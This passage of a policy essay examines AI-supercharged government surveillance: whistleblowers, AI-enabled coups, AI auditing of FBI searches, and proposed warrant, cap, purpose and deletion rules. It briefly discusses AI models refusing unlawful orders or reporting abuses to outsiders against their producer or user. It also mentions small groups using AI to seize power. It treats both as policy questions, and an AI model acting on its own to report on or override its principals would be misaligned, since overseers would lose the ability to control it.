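The security researcher Bruce Schneier and Jonathon Penney, who studied Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden leak, doubt that the past offers much guidance. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Schneier on Security), they write that there are "no real historical precursors" and that the FBI's index cards and East Germany's informants look archaic by comparison. They expect AI systems to detect even minor offences and punish them immediately. They worry most that people will stop experimenting. Same-sex relationships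 and marijuana became widely accepted only after many people had broken the law for decades, and constant observation would have made that much harder.

They are right about observational capacity, since no earlier government could read everything its citizens wrote. But their claim is too strong when applied to the checks. Whether a person or a model analyzes the records, lawyers can stretch the word "relevant" in secret, and a judge who sees only the government's evidence is at the same disadvantage. The history helps much less in predicting how people will behave once they assume that software reads all their messages.

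### Fewer people to object

Many of the exposures that led to reform began with an insider. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers it examined worked for the organization whose conduct they reported. At least 87 percent seem to have had moral motives, and only 13 percent sought anonymity. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. The study covers only people who came forward, so its figures do not show how many employees knew something and kept quiet.

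Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation it would once have needed. Similarly, a surveillance program with fewer analysts has fewer people who could expose it. Suppose each person who knows about a secret program has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing it in any year. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is 63 percent. The chance drops to about 10 percent with 100 people and 1 percent with ten.

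Real employees do not decide independently, and involving many people has never guaranteed a leak. SHAMROCK stayed secret for thirty years even though cable companies, the Army and the NSA took part. The calculation also leaves out how much each person can reveal. The burglars in Media, Pennsylvania, took about 1,000 documents, while the House intelligence committee put Snowden's total at 1.5 million. Engineers have to install an AI system, connect it to data and repair it, and one engineer may be able to see more of a program than a hundred analysts who each knew a single case.

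Automated logs can also provide evidence of misuse. Reporters used them to uncover misuse of Flock's license plate cameras, but the FBI's filtering tool left auditors nothing to examine. A log helps only if it covers every route to the data, if the people it might embarrass can't edit it, and if somebody outside the agency can read it.

Davidson and colleagues also propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. A surveillance model could similarly refuse an unlawful order. But it might treat an order as lawful because a secret court had approved it, as one did the bulk collection of telephone records. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic is another obstacle because it lets the government exclude suppliers that train such refusals into their models.

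A model that reported abuses to outsiders would face further difficulties. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that an AI agent, unlike a human employee, has at least two masters. The organization that produced it can inspect and change its internal workings, while the user can only watch its outward behaviour and perhaps adjust some of it. Either might prevent a report. On a classified network, the producer may not know what the model has seen. Refusals and reports by AI could expose some crude abuses, but for now they are a poor substitute for a person willing to testify.

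### AI that checks the watchers

The same technology can reduce the labor that oversight requires. In 2021 the FBI counted nearly 3 million search terms for Americans in its Section 702 data. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would have taken 125 people a year. A language model could compare the agent's stated reason for each search with the case file.

Suppose that 1 percent of the 3 million searches were improper, and that the model caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 27,000 improper searches and 29,700 proper ones. At the same five minutes each, three people could recheck all the flagged searches in a year. Nearly half the flags would be correct, compared with one in 1,000 in the imaginary search for terrorists, because improper searches would be much more common than terrorists. A false alarm would also be less harmful, since an official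 would spend a few minutes explaining a search, rather than a member of the public being visited by the police.

By 2025 the FBI's total had fallen to 7,413, which one person could review in about four months, so human auditors are enough. AI would help more in auditing systems that many officers use every day, such as license plate searches and purchased location data.

The harder problem is access. An auditor who sees only the search log can check whether the agent typed a reason, but needs the case file to check whether the reason was true. The auditor must also be able to find tools that create no log. Auditing an intelligence agency this way requires security clearances, a model that runs on classified computers and a legal right to test the systems directly. If the agency chooses that model and writes its instructions, it is largely auditing itself. An outside auditor would need to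 control both and be allowed to tell Congress or a court what it found.

Such a system would hold a detailed record of whom the government suspects. Confining it to the agency's secure network reduces the risk of theft, but makes the auditor depend on the agency for computers and maintenance. Congress would still need to give the auditor secure funding and protection from dismissal, because software cannot make officials act on its findings.

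### Rules for inference itself

Most surveillance law regulates how the government gets data. Four kinds of rule could regulate what it does afterwards.

**Warrants for queries** are the most developed of these checks. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) explains that the bill would require a warrant to read Americans' messages in Section 702 data, with exceptions for emergencies and consent. The government would also need a warrant to obtain Americans' location data by any means, or to demand their browsing histories, searches or conversations with AI chatbots. Companies could still voluntarily hand over much of the browsing, search and chatbot data. If the warrant rule for messages applies only when an official asks for a particular American's messages, it may not cover a system that monitors all the messages and picks out names.

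Congress has considered weaker substitutes. In April the House passed a three-year renewal that added oversight and criminal penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the Senate did not take it up. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), EPIC blames the June lapse on Republican leaders' refusal to allow votes on meaningful reforms. Criminal penalties might deter an agent from looking up a former girlfriend, but not an agency from running searches its lawyers have approved.

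A warrant rule also has to cover conclusions that the government buys. Instead of buying location records, an agency could pay a contractor for a list of people who probably attended a protest. *From Data to Decisions* proposes treating the acquisition of detailed behavioural data or a model's outputs as a search, even when they come through a private company. This would close the gap, but courts would have to accept that people have a constitutional interest in a company's predictions about them. That conflicts with *Miller*, in which the Supreme Court treated a customer's bank records as the bank's own. Limiting what companies collect would also leave the government less to buy. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues on TeachPrivacy that reforming the Fourth Amendment and government surveillance will not be enough to protect people from authoritarian uses of their data.

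**Caps on the number of people analyzed** would most directly replace the limit that expense once imposed. Their effect depends on whom they count. If an agency may report on only 10,000 people a year, it can still scan all 260 million adults and choose the 10,000 who interest it most. A cap that counts everyone whose data the software examines would rule out mass screening, but also some useful searches for an unknown suspect. A cap on targets may do little, since just 40 targets yielded 534 million call records for the NSA in 2017. A workable law might limit both how many people an agency scans and how many it reports on, and let a judge raise either limit for a specific emergency.

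**Purpose limits** work best when they leave the agency little room for interpretation. The Foundation for American Innovation says the 2024 ban on Section 702 searches meant only to find evidence of a crime had little practical effect, because agents can describe most searches as also serving foreign intelligence. AI makes such a rule harder to enforce, because one analysis can serve many purposes. A profile compiled to check a benefit claim may also reveal the claimant's religion, friends and immigration status. The German constitutional court requires stronger grounds for more powerful analysis, which avoids some of this difficulty by restricting the method as well as the purpose.

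**Deletion** is useful because a later government cannot undo it. An agency that has destroyed its old location records cannot analyze them with next year's AI model. But a deletion rule must also cover what the agency derived from the records. The NSA's five-year limit on telephone records, for instance, did not cover the results of searches of those records. An AI system can produce summaries, risk scores and lists of associates that remain useful after the originals are deleted. Deleting everything quickly would sometimes destroy evidence of a crime that nobody had yet reported. It would also accomplish little if the agency could buy the same records again from a broker.
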